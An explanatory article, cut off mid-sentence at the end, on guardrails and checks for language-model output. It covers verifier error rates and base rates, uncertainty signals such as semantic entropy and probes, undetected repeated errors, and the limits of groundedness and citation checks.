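# Guardrails, output checks and user warnings for unreliable AI models: what they catch and what they miss

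## What are guardrails, output checks and warnings, and how is a check's accuracy measured?

Guardrails are automatic steps around a language model that pass, block, change or flag its output. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting one fragment after another, which doesn't guarantee that the text is true. Companies that use them to answer customers, summarise records or draft code therefore add guardrails between the model and the reader. The model that writes the answer is called the generator. The part of a guardrail that decides whether an answer is acceptable is called the check, or verifier, and it may be a fixed rule, a test, a statistic or another model. Some systems add a correction pass, in which a model revises the answer. Others show a warning, which is a message or mark telling the reader that the answer may be wrong.

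### How dependable models are without a check

The best models of late 2026 answer most questions correctly, but they are less good at doing so every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right. The same five averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they got credit for a family only if they answered all four variants correctly across repeated attempts. With four attempts, all five succeeded at least once in every family, so inability does not explain the drop.

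These error rates do not represent everyday use. The researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the set is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and those errors do not arise in a system that handles only text.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares 21 models' answers to several wordings of each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Median accuracy was 93.8%, but the median share of problems that a model solved under every wording was only 77.8%. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that small error rates also compound when a program strings many answers together. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and failures are independent, a 23-step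 task fails slightly more often than it succeeds.

Asking the model the same question again can expose an error if the wrong answer changes between attempts, but not if the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time.

### Kinds of error

A model's tone is a poor guide to whether its output is incomplete, unsupported or wrong, which are different faults. Models can be fluent and confident in all three cases, as Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*.

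A bank's customer-service assistant makes a convenient example. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, a page of documentation from Amazon's cloud-computing business, supposes that the assistant works from a short list of fees. Opening a checking account is free and keeping it costs $10 a month. International transfers cost 1%, domestic transfers cost nothing, and the charge for paying a credit-card bill late is 23.99%. A model with that list in front of it can still go wrong in several ways:

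- It can invent a fact, such as a $50 reward for new customers that the bank has never offered.
- It can make a claim that the source does not support. In one of AWS's examples the answer gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge, when the list has that figure only for late payments.
- It can reason badly from correct facts. A customer who sends $500 abroad twice in a year will pay $130 in all, and the model, having found both the $10 and the 1%, arrives at $125.
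- It can leave something out. "Opening an account is free" is true, and useless to a customer who wants to know what the account costs and never learns of the monthly fee.
- It can give the right answer to the wrong question, for instance by quoting the late-payment charge on a credit card to someone who asked about a checking account.

A claim's groundedness is whether a given source supports it, which is separate from whether the claim is true. Invented facts and unsupported claims often overlap, but a claim can be true even if the source doesn't mention it, and an outdated source can support a false claim.

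Invented facts are common and get most of the attention, but in some settings they are a minority of errors. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) classifies 59 errors that experts confirmed in answers about European heart-disease guidelines. Of these, 42.4% were wrong numeric thresholds, 23.7% were mistakes in the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10.2% were fabricated attributions. Readers can't tell that a threshold is wrong without checking the guideline.

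### From question to outcome

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant how much a checking account costs. The software retrieves the list of fees and passes it to the generator along with the question. The generator writes that the fee is $10 a month and that the bank waives it for balances above $1,500, but the list contains no such waiver.

The check receives the list, the question and the draft before the customer sees anything. AWS's check gives the draft separate scores for grounding (whether the list supports the answer) and relevance (whether the answer addresses the question). The bank sets a minimum for each score, and a draft that falls below either minimum fails. If both minimums are 0.7 and this draft scores 0.5 for grounding, it fails.

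The bank's engineers choose what happens next. If the draft had cleared both minimums, it would pass, and the customer would read it unchanged. Since it failed, the system can block it and show a fixed message instead, such as an apology and a telephone number. Withholding an answer because it is too likely to be wrong is called abstention, and here the customer also loses the correct half of the answer. The system can instead repair the draft, either by deleting the sentence about the waiver or by sending the text back to the generator with a note on what failed. It can escalate the draft to a bank employee, who reads it and decides what to do. Or it can warn the customer by showing the whole draft, including the waiver, with a notice that it may contain mistakes and a link to the list of fees.

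Ready-made software offers much the same options. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, a manual page for a widely used programming library, lists the actions a developer can choose for a failed check. The library can record the failure without taking further action, withhold the output, remove only the field that failed, correct the text with code, or ask the model again with an automatically written explanation of which criteria it missed. It can also raise an exception, an error signal that the developer's own code must handle. A developer who wants human review would add it in that code.

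The same tools also screen for misuse, such as hate speech or requests for dangerous instructions, which is a different problem from unreliable output. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) surveyed many types of guardrails in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* and concluded that they "detect and mitigate, but rarely guarantee safety". One reason they give is that many checks are themselves trained models, which also make errors.

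### The two error rates of a check

A check can err by letting a wrong output through or by stopping a correct one. Its false-acceptance rate, α, is the share of wrong outputs it lets through, and its true-acceptance rate, β, is the share of correct outputs it lets through. A perfect check has α = 0 and β = 1. A check that decides by coin toss has α = β = 0.5, so it discards half of the outputs without making the rest any more accurate.

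In any check that compares a score with a threshold, raising the threshold stops more wrong answers, which lowers α, but also stops more correct ones, which lowers β. AWS does not allow a threshold of 1 because it would block every answer, making the check useless even though no errors would get through.

Neither rate alone gives the reliability of the answers that a customer ends up reading. That also depends on p, the accuracy before checking, meaning the share of the generator's outputs that are correct to begin with. Out of all outputs, a share pβ is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)α is wrong and passes. The residual error rate is the share of wrong outputs among those that passed:

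residual error rate = (1 − p)α / [(1 − p)α + pβ]

If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, p is 95%. If the check catches 80% of wrong answers (α = 0.2) and wrongly flags 10% of right ones (β = 0.9), it flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones, so 40 of its 135 flags are correct. The other 865 answers pass, and 10 of them are wrong, a residual error rate of 1.2%.

Suppose the bank then switches to a better generator that gets only 10 answers in 1,000 wrong, but keeps the same check.

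| | 50 of 1,000 wrong | 10 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before checking (p) | 95% | 99% |
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Right answers flagged | 95 | 99 |
| Total flags | 135 | 107 |
| Share of flags that are real | 30% | 7% |
| Answers passed | 865 | 893 |
| Wrong answers among those passed | 10 | 2 |
| Residual error rate | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The customers are better off, but the employee who reviews the flags still has to read 107 of them to find 8 errors. The check works as well as before, but wrong answers have become rare, while it still flags one right answer in ten and there are now slightly more right answers to flag. Doctors see the same effect when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. As the generator improves, a larger share of the check's flags are false alarms, and each one takes up a reviewer's time or deprives a customer of a good answer.

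The check also adds less accuracy when the generator is stronger. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) defines a verifier's gain as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of the generator alone. The gain in the example is 3.8 percentage points with the weaker generator and 0.8 with the stronger one.

### Base rates in practice

Conferences that screen papers for fabricated references already face the problem that most flags can be wrong when fabrications are rare. Kim and colleagues tested 13 independent tools on a mixture of genuine and fabricated references. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 working without any database, flagged 83.7% of the fabricated references and 41.1% of the genuine ones. About 71% of its flags were right in the test set, where 54% of the references were fabricated. If it flagged references at the same rates in a pile of submissions where 2% are fabricated,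 only about 4% of its flags would be right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have the highest share of correct flags among the 13 in such a pile, about 16%, because it flagged only 5% of the genuine references in the test. However, it missed more than half of the fabricated ones.

Checks can detect errors much better when a program can calculate the right answer. In *FormaFin* (Hall and Eiers, 2026), small models translated clauses of corporate loan agreements into logical formulas. A program then used each formula to calculate whether the borrower was keeping to the agreement, and compared the result with another language model's answer. On a benchmark of 2,527 questions about 143 such clauses, the check caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of the other models' errors. If two separately trained models translate a clause into formulas that are not equivalent, the clause goes to a human analyst.

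The loan agreements also show that p is not fixed for a given model. One large open model in the study answered 94.6% of questions correctly when the borrower was 20% clear of a limit, but 52.2% when the borrower was 1% to 5% over it. With the check from the worked example, the residual error rate would be about 1.3% on the easy questions and 17% on the breaches, which a lender most needs to get right. An average over all questions would not show this difference.

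### Measuring α and β

The worked example held α constant while the generator improved, which probably overstates how well the check would perform. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that α has to be measured on the generator's own errors, because a check can be excellent at finding random or artificial mistakes and still accept the ones its generator tends to make. A kind of error that the generator makes and the check reliably accepts is a blind spot. The paper also cites evidence that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second column of the table, the check would catch 5 of the 10 errors instead of 8, and the residual error rate would be 0.6% rather than 0.2%.

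Measuring a check's accuracy also requires deciding what counts as an error. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* reports that auditors reviewed 606 flags on the cardiology answers. They classed 284 as true errors by the model and 235 as mistakes by the verifier, and attributed the other 87 to differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. Citation errors are also hard to define. A real paper listed under the wrong conference is inaccurate, but not everyone would call it fabricated, and Kim and colleagues found that the choice of definition changes which tool ranks first.

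A company can estimate both rates on its own traffic before the check affects any customer. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, in which the guardrail records what it finds but takes no action. People then have to label a sample of both flagged and passed answers, because the errors the check missed are all among the answers it passed. With the stronger generator in the example, 2 of the 893 passed answers contain errors, so a reviewer would read roughly 450 of them for each missed error found.

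## Can a model's own uncertainty reveal its errors?

Some checks use signs of uncertainty in the generator itself, so they need no source document, test or second model. The four common signals are the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it computes for its words, disagreement among several of its answers to the same question, and patterns in the network's internal activity. The system uses a signal to score each answer and flags the answer if the score passes a threshold. These checks catch many errors that change from one attempt to the next, but they do much worse when the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time.

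Researchers usually report how well a signal works as its AUC, or "area under the curve" (some papers write AUROC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means the signal separates wrong answers from correct ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to look safer than correct ones. Because the AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, it doesn't determine the false-acceptance rate α or the true-acceptance rate β, which depend on the threshold that the engineers choose.

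### Stated confidence

A system can prompt the model to state its confidence in an answer as a percentage. These percentages are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. For example, answers given with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time.

Commercial models vary widely in how well their stated confidence predicts their errors. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 multiple-choice questions and computed a Brier score for each. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did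 worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, mostly because it was severely overconfident on questions about physical situations and the exact words of books. The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so it does not measure calibration alone.

Badly calibrated confidence estimates can still rank answers usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its chances of solving open conjectures in geometric analysis. Over the 87 problems in the main analysis, it forecast 62% success on average but solved only 9, about 10%. Its forecasts still ranked solved problems above unsolved ones better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems,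 which is a different task from rating a finished answer.

On some tasks, higher stated confidence doesn't even mean an answer is more likely to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the narrow task of attributing texts to authors by age. In five of the six, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence also differed greatly between models, so a high figure mostly reflected which model produced it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that smaller models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

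### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every candidate token before choosing one. Low probabilities for the chosen tokens suggest that the model had plausible alternatives. The usual confidence score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' probabilities. The model computes these probabilities anyway, but providers of commercial models often don't release them.

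Averaging a model's uncertainty over an answer can hide one doubtful word. Suppose an answer about bank fees has five tokens, and the model gives four of them a probability of 0.99 and the amount a probability of 0.3. Averaging the logarithms gives a typical probability of 0.78, which looks fairly safe, but the amount is the only token that matters, and it was more likely than not to come out differently. Some detectors therefore use the lowest probability in the answer instead. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combines the average uncertainty with the maximum, and reports the best results among methods that need only one answer and no access to the model's internals.

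Token probabilities also mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording. "It costs $10 a month" and "The monthly fee is $10" split the probability between them although they mean the same thing. A method called P(True) avoids this by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and reading the probability of "true". This takes one more pass through the model.

### Disagreement among repeated samples

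Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. In 2023, Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT, which uses this variation to look for errors. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the system generates several more answers and tests whether they support each claim in the main one. If the main answer mentions a $50 reward for new customers and none of the others do, the model probably made it up.

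Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in the same year, and a fuller version by Farquhar and colleagues appeared in *Nature* in 2024. It measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings:

1. The system samples several answers to the question.
2. A separate language-inference model compares them in pairs. Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other, so differences in wording don't count.
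3. The share of answers in each cluster, P(c), serves as an estimate of that meaning's probability.
4. The system computes the entropy of those shares:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Suppose the bank's assistant answers a question about the monthly fee ten times. Six answers give $10, three say that the account is free, and one gives $12. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score 2.30, the maximum. If all ten answers agree, there is one cluster with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0 the score is 0. This is true whether they all give $10 or all say that the account is free, so the score can't distinguish a consistently wrong answer from a consistently right one.

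Long answers contain many claims, so some versions score each claim separately. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) takes 25 samples and sorts them by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither, then computes the entropy over those three groups.

Sampling several answers takes several times the computation of producing one, and the benefit over signals from a single answer can be small. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting which mathematics problems a 4-billion-parameter model could solve. On a scale from 0 to 1 that averages performance on solvable and unsolvable problems, the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, agreement among five answers scored 0.78, and semantic entropy over five answers scored 0.75. Training the model to decide before answering whether to attempt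 a problem or hand it to a stronger system raised the score of its own judgement from 0.51 to 0.80. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that on very small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, semantic entropy rated correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

### Hidden states

At each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers record the hidden states for answers they know to be right or wrong, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to use those states to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe in *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) averages the hidden states over an answer's tokens, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. It multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight and converts the sum into an estimated probability that the answer is correct. The probe adds almost no computation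 because the model already produces the hidden states, but it can only be used by someone with access to them.

A model's hidden states can contain information about whether its answer is correct that its stated confidence lacks. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts an estimate of accuracy from the hidden states and adjusts the model's activations so that the stated percentage matches that estimate. This lowered the calibration error in every model tested.

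A probe's AUC can be misleading, however. Wang trained the same kind of probe on an untrained network with random weights and got 0.625 from surface features of the text, so a fair baseline for a probe on that task is about 0.63. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can also succeed by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything about the particular answer. Some experiments give the probe a true and a false answer to every question, and *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) says this favours probes over methods based on sampling. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on one set of questions did poorly on another.

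### Repeated errors

The literature has no settled name for errors that recur. In work on semantic entropy, "confabulations" are arbitrary wrong answers, which change between samples. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for errors that persist however the question is phrased. Calling the first kind "varying" errors and the second kind "repeated" errors avoids the confusion.

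All four signals get weaker when errors repeat, some more than others. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted an error as repeated if 15 further samples all meant the same as the original wrong answer. It tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using one set of trivia questions and one of science questions. The table gives the range of AUCs across the eight combinations of model and question set.

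| Signal | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

A repeated error has a semantic entropy of zero or close to it, so it looks safer than correct answers that vary a little between samples. Semantic entropy can therefore fall below 0.5.

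Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As size increased, varying errors fell sharply while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so repeated errors made up a growing share of the total.

### The Detectability Gap

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) compares the two kinds of error in the most detail. It tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 write from left to right, like most chatbots. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and fill it in over many steps. Each model answered 200 to 1,050 questions from each of three factual question sets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA), and answered each question three times.

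A question counted as an error if none of the three answers contained the correct one. The error counted as repeated if at least two answers matched, and as varying if all three differed. For example, LLaDA answered three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when the correct answer is football. Asked who composed "The Mission", it answered "various", James Horner and The Doors, when the composer was Ennio Morricone. This standard for repetition is looser than that of Tan and colleagues, which a model would not meet by giving the same wrong answer two times in three.

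Disagreement among the three answers separated varying errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.96. For repeated errors, the AUC was 0.34 to 0.55, about as good as guessing or worse. The difference between the two AUCs ranged from 0.35 to 0.46 across the twelve combinations of model and question set.

Part of this gap follows from the definitions. Darshan and colleagues sorted errors by how well the answers agreed, then tested a score based on how much they disagreed, and the two measures had correlations between −0.94 and −1.00. An error was classed as repeated because the answers agreed, so it can't also get a high disagreement score. The researchers therefore treat the raw gap as a description of agreement-based detection, not as independent evidence that repeated errors are harder to find.

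They then kept the groups fixed and changed the score:

- **Different words.** They compared all the content words in the three full responses, ignoring which part was the answer. Varying errors were still easier to detect, by 0.13 to 0.29.
- **Different meanings.** They converted each response into a numerical representation of its meaning and measured the distances between them. The gap was 0.08 to 0.26.
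- **Separate samples.** For 150 questions they had 18 answers each from LLaDA. Nine decided which group an error belonged to, and the other nine supplied the score. The gap stayed clear on two question sets but almost vanished on PopQA, where the meaning-based gap averaged 0.02.
- **A single answer.** For the two diffusion models they used only the steps by which one answer took shape, with no comparison between samples. Varying errors were easier to detect in all six tests, but the difference was statistically significant in only four.

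The first two tests still measure variation among the same three answers, so they are only partly independent of the grouping. The single-answer test doesn't measure that variation, and it gives the smallest and least certain gaps. Tan and colleagues' results support a real difference, because P(True) and probes don't compare samples either, and both did worse on repeated errors in every combination. Repeated errors do seem harder to detect, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

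The share of errors that repeat depends heavily on the model. It was 59% to 77% for LLaDA, Qwen and Llama, and 16% to 30% for Dream. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's errors varied, and on 17 the reverse was true. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA gave *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. The share also depends on how strictly answers are matched. When the researchers required answers to imply each other, as semantic entropy does, the overall range fell from 16–77% to 7–56%.

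A detector's overall AUC is the average of its AUCs on repeated and varying errors, weighted by how common each kind is. For LLaDA on TriviaQA, 77.4% of errors repeated, so the overall AUC was 0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963, or 0.61, even though the detector was nearly perfect on varying errors. If a company switches to a larger generator that makes fewer varying errors, the overall AUC can fall even if the detector works as well as before on each kind.

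Repeated errors can have a large effect on customers. Suppose that half of the 50 wrong answers in 1,000 are repeated errors, and that a disagreement check catches every varying error but no repeated one. The check then accepts half of the wrong answers, a false-acceptance rate of 0.5, however carefully the engineers set the threshold. If it also wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, 25 wrong and 855 right answers reach customers, a residual error rate of 2.8%.

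### Signals that catch some repeated errors

Other signals catch some errors that disagreement misses. In the single-answer test on diffusion models, a classifier detected repeated errors with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.79. It used when each word of the answer became fixed, how confident the model was before that point, and how much the confidence jumped. Confidence alone barely differed between right and wrong answers, with LLaDA averaging 0.951 on correct TriviaQA answers and 0.950 on wrong ones. Models that write from left to right don't fill in words this way, so they have no such steps to examine.

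Wang set the probe a strict test, using only numerical questions about company filings for which eight further samples all agreed with the model's original answer. Between 15% and 23% of these unanimous answers were wrong. The probe separated them from the correct ones with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.77, against 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single signal from token probabilities or P(True). That is a modest gain over the 0.63 baseline from the random network. AUC also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when a probe was moved between two sets of financial questions. The probe could still help a company decide which answers its staff should read. If reviewers read the most suspicious 20% of one model's answers, they would find 45% of all its errors, compared with 37% using P(True) and 20% by picking at random.

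Gradient sensitivity tests how fragile an answer is inside the network. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, start from the hypothesis that a fact learned from many contexts survives small disturbances, while a memorised error depends on a narrow configuration of the weights. Their method has three steps. It first finds the key name in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan". It then computes the gradient for that name, meaning the direction and size of the change in the network's last block of weights that would make the name more likely. Finally it adds random noise to the numerical form of the question and computes the gradient again. The score is the size of the original gradient multiplied by a measure of how far its direction has shifted:

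S = ‖g_clean‖ × (1 − cosine similarity of g_clean and g_noisy)

Liew and colleagues tested this method on questions where five samples mostly agreed. Its AUC was 0.70 to 0.78 across two Llama models and three question sets, higher than every rival method. The lead was about 0.12 on one question set, SQuAD, but 0.01 or less in two of the six tests. They describe the method as stable under different amounts of noise, yet in their general test on SQuAD, one model's AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 depending on the amount. The method also needs the model's weights, takes extra computation and works best when the answer is a name. They warn that it may flag true but rare facts, because models may memorise those in the same brittle way.

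Some wrong answers come from a misleading phrase in the question. In an example from *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with the All-Stars. It picks Clapton, although the second clue rules him out. The paper's detector removes the most influential phrase and measures how the model's preference between the two candidates changes. The model often switches to the right answer if its original one was wrong, and tends to become undecided if it was correct. On questions where the model demonstrably had the necessary fact, the detector's AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.52 for semantic entropy and 0.59 for SelfCheckGPT.

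The study did not score repeated errors separately. The method needs a rival answer for comparison and many passes through the model. Tong and colleagues also class 48% of one model's TriviaQA errors as wrong knowledge, meaning that the model has learned something false. Such answers can be confident and consistent, and the researchers recommend checking them against outside evidence.

A less demanding step is to invite the model to admit uncertainty. Kim, Gal and colleagues gave two models about ten rewordings of each question, under several instructions. Without an invitation to say "I don't know", 36% of wrong answers were persistent errors, meaning that the model was wrong under every version and never expressed doubt. When one of the instructions included the invitation, the figure fell to 4%, because the model expressed doubt at least once in most of the other cases. The remaining persistent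 errors were harder to catch, and detectors based on uncertainty missed 50% of them on average, compared with 34% without the invitation. Persistent errors are not quite the same as repeated ones, since the model can give different wrong answers to different wordings.

These five groups tested ways to detect repeated and persistent errors only on open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models. The frontier studies by ffrench-Constant and colleagues and Khaitan and colleagues measured only stated confidence and did not separate repeated from varying errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models did not fail any family of questions on every attempt, which hints that many of their errors vary. But its questions were easy, so the result provides little evidence of how often a frontier model repeats an error on a subject where it has learned something false.

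## What does it prove that an answer matches its sources?

An answer that matches its sources is only as reliable as those sources. A groundedness check automatically compares the answer with the sources, so it can catch errors that a model repeats with complete confidence. But it can't determine whether the sources are correct, and it doesn't cover documents that the system failed to find or facts that the answer leaves out.

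### How a groundedness check works

A typical groundedness check has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate factual claims.
2. The system searches the source documents for the passages most relevant to each claim.
3. A model decides whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or don't address it.
4. The system combines the verdicts into a score for the whole answer.

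*Deepchecks* (2026) describes a commercial product that works much like this but gives each claim a numerical score instead of a verdict. The model in step 3 can be a general chatbot or a small model trained for the job. Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* that small trained models were about as accurate as GPT-4o and far faster.

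Suppose the bank from the earlier example revises its list of fees, so that domestic transfers are free online but cost $5 at a branch. A customer asks about fees, and the assistant replies: "A checking account costs $10 a month. Domestic transfers are free. New customers get a $50 reward." The check finds three claims:

- **The account costs $10 a month.** The list gives the same figure, so it supports the claim. If the answer had given $15, the list would contradict it.
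- **Domestic transfers are free.** The list supports this only for online transfers. The answer has dropped the qualifier, and a customer who goes to a branch will pay $5.
- **New customers get a $50 reward.** No passage addresses this.

The second claim is the hardest to classify. A check with only three verdicts must assign it one of them, and a lenient check will pass it. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports written by models, adds a verdict for partial support. Its instructions require the checking model to preserve "all conditions, scale, dates, denominator and qualifications".

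The overall score depends on that choice. *GSAR* (2026) explains that RAGAS, an open-source tool, reports the share of claims that the source supports. The bank's answer would score 0.67 if the second claim passed and 0.33 if it failed. An average can hide a serious error, since an answer with nine supported claims and one invented fee scores 0.9. Engineers can instead reject any answer that contains a failed claim, but then each claim adds another chance of a false alarm. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject about 40% of ten-claim answers that are entirely correct.

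Finding an answer's words in the source doesn't prove that the source supports the answer, because a figure such as the bank's 23.99% can appear there in another context. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured this overlap when models fill in values for other software to use. Between 51% and 57% of the values the models made up also appeared somewhere in the conversation.

A check can also miss a claim that never reaches the list in step 1. In *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026), a model explains credit-card recommendations and supplies a separate list of the names, numbers and evidence it used. The check compares that list with the data, so it doesn't inspect a number that appears in the explanation but not in the list. It also requires exact matches. On four items, it rejected values that all three human raters accepted, mostly because of differences such as 2400.0 versus 2400.00.

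### Groundedness and truth

A claim can be grounded or ungrounded, and it can be true or false. The bank's assistant could produce all four combinations:

| Case | Claim | Fee list | Actual policy | Result of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded and true | The account costs $10 a month | $10 | $10 | Pass |
| Grounded but false | International transfers cost 1% | 1%, not updated since last year | 2% | Pass |
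| True but ungrounded | Students pay no monthly fee | Not mentioned | Students pay no fee | Flag |
| Neither | New customers get $50 | Not mentioned | No reward | Flag |

The check separates the first two rows from the last two, but it can't distinguish the current fee from the outdated one, or the real student discount from the invented reward. If the bank corrected its list, all four verdicts would match the truth, so keeping the documents up to date can raise accuracy as much as improving the check.

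Some fields have their own rules about which sources count. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation doesn't make a legal claim reliable, because the cited authority must also apply in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date, and its status matters. A model could summarise a court ruling accurately and still mislead a client if a higher court has since overturned it.

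### Missing sources and omissions

The check examines only the claims that an answer makes, so it doesn't detect missing information. Suppose the bank announced a $5 charge for unused accounts in a separate notice. The answer "A checking account costs $10 a month" gets a perfect score whether the search missed the notice or the search found it and the model left the charge out.

A good system should decline to answer when the right document is missing. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (*MuninAI*, 2026) tested this with a research assistant that searches a laboratory's own collection of papers. They took questions it had answered correctly and removed the paper containing each answer. The assistant then declined about nine in ten questions when running on either of two Qwen models, and eight in ten when running on a smaller OpenAI model.

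Omissions can make a conclusion stronger than the evidence behind it, even if every cited document partly supports it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this smoothing. In one of its examples, a report on how an AI system can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones advised against permanently freezing the important parts of the network, although its sources also contained evidence that freezing works.

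To detect smoothing, the researchers had one model search all the cited documents for evidence supporting each main conclusion, and another search for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A third model scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. These figures may be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more in a sample. The method covers only the documents that a report cites, so it can't find evidence that the original search missed.

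### How often citations fail

The largest recent study of citations is *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). In March and April 2026, the researchers asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 online question-and-answer communities. They downloaded the cited pages and had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, check 761,495 citations for two main faults.

The first fault, found in 30.6% of citations, was that the page didn't support the sentence citing it. In 24.5% of citations the page supported none of the claims, and in 6.1% it offered only tangential evidence. In another 7.1% the sentence dropped an important qualifier, and in 1.1% it contradicted the source or turned a cautious statement into a firm one. A stricter count that included these would be 38.8%.

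The second fault, an unsuitable kind of source, affected 27.1% of citations. Seo and colleagues rated each type of source separately for each subject, so a forum scores well for programming and badly for medicine. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered a question about exercising after giving blood with wording that closely matched a fitness app's blog, but a company's marketing blog is weak evidence for medical advice. Unsuitable sources made up 38.3% of citations on medicine, law and finance, and 21.1% on other subjects.

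Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other:

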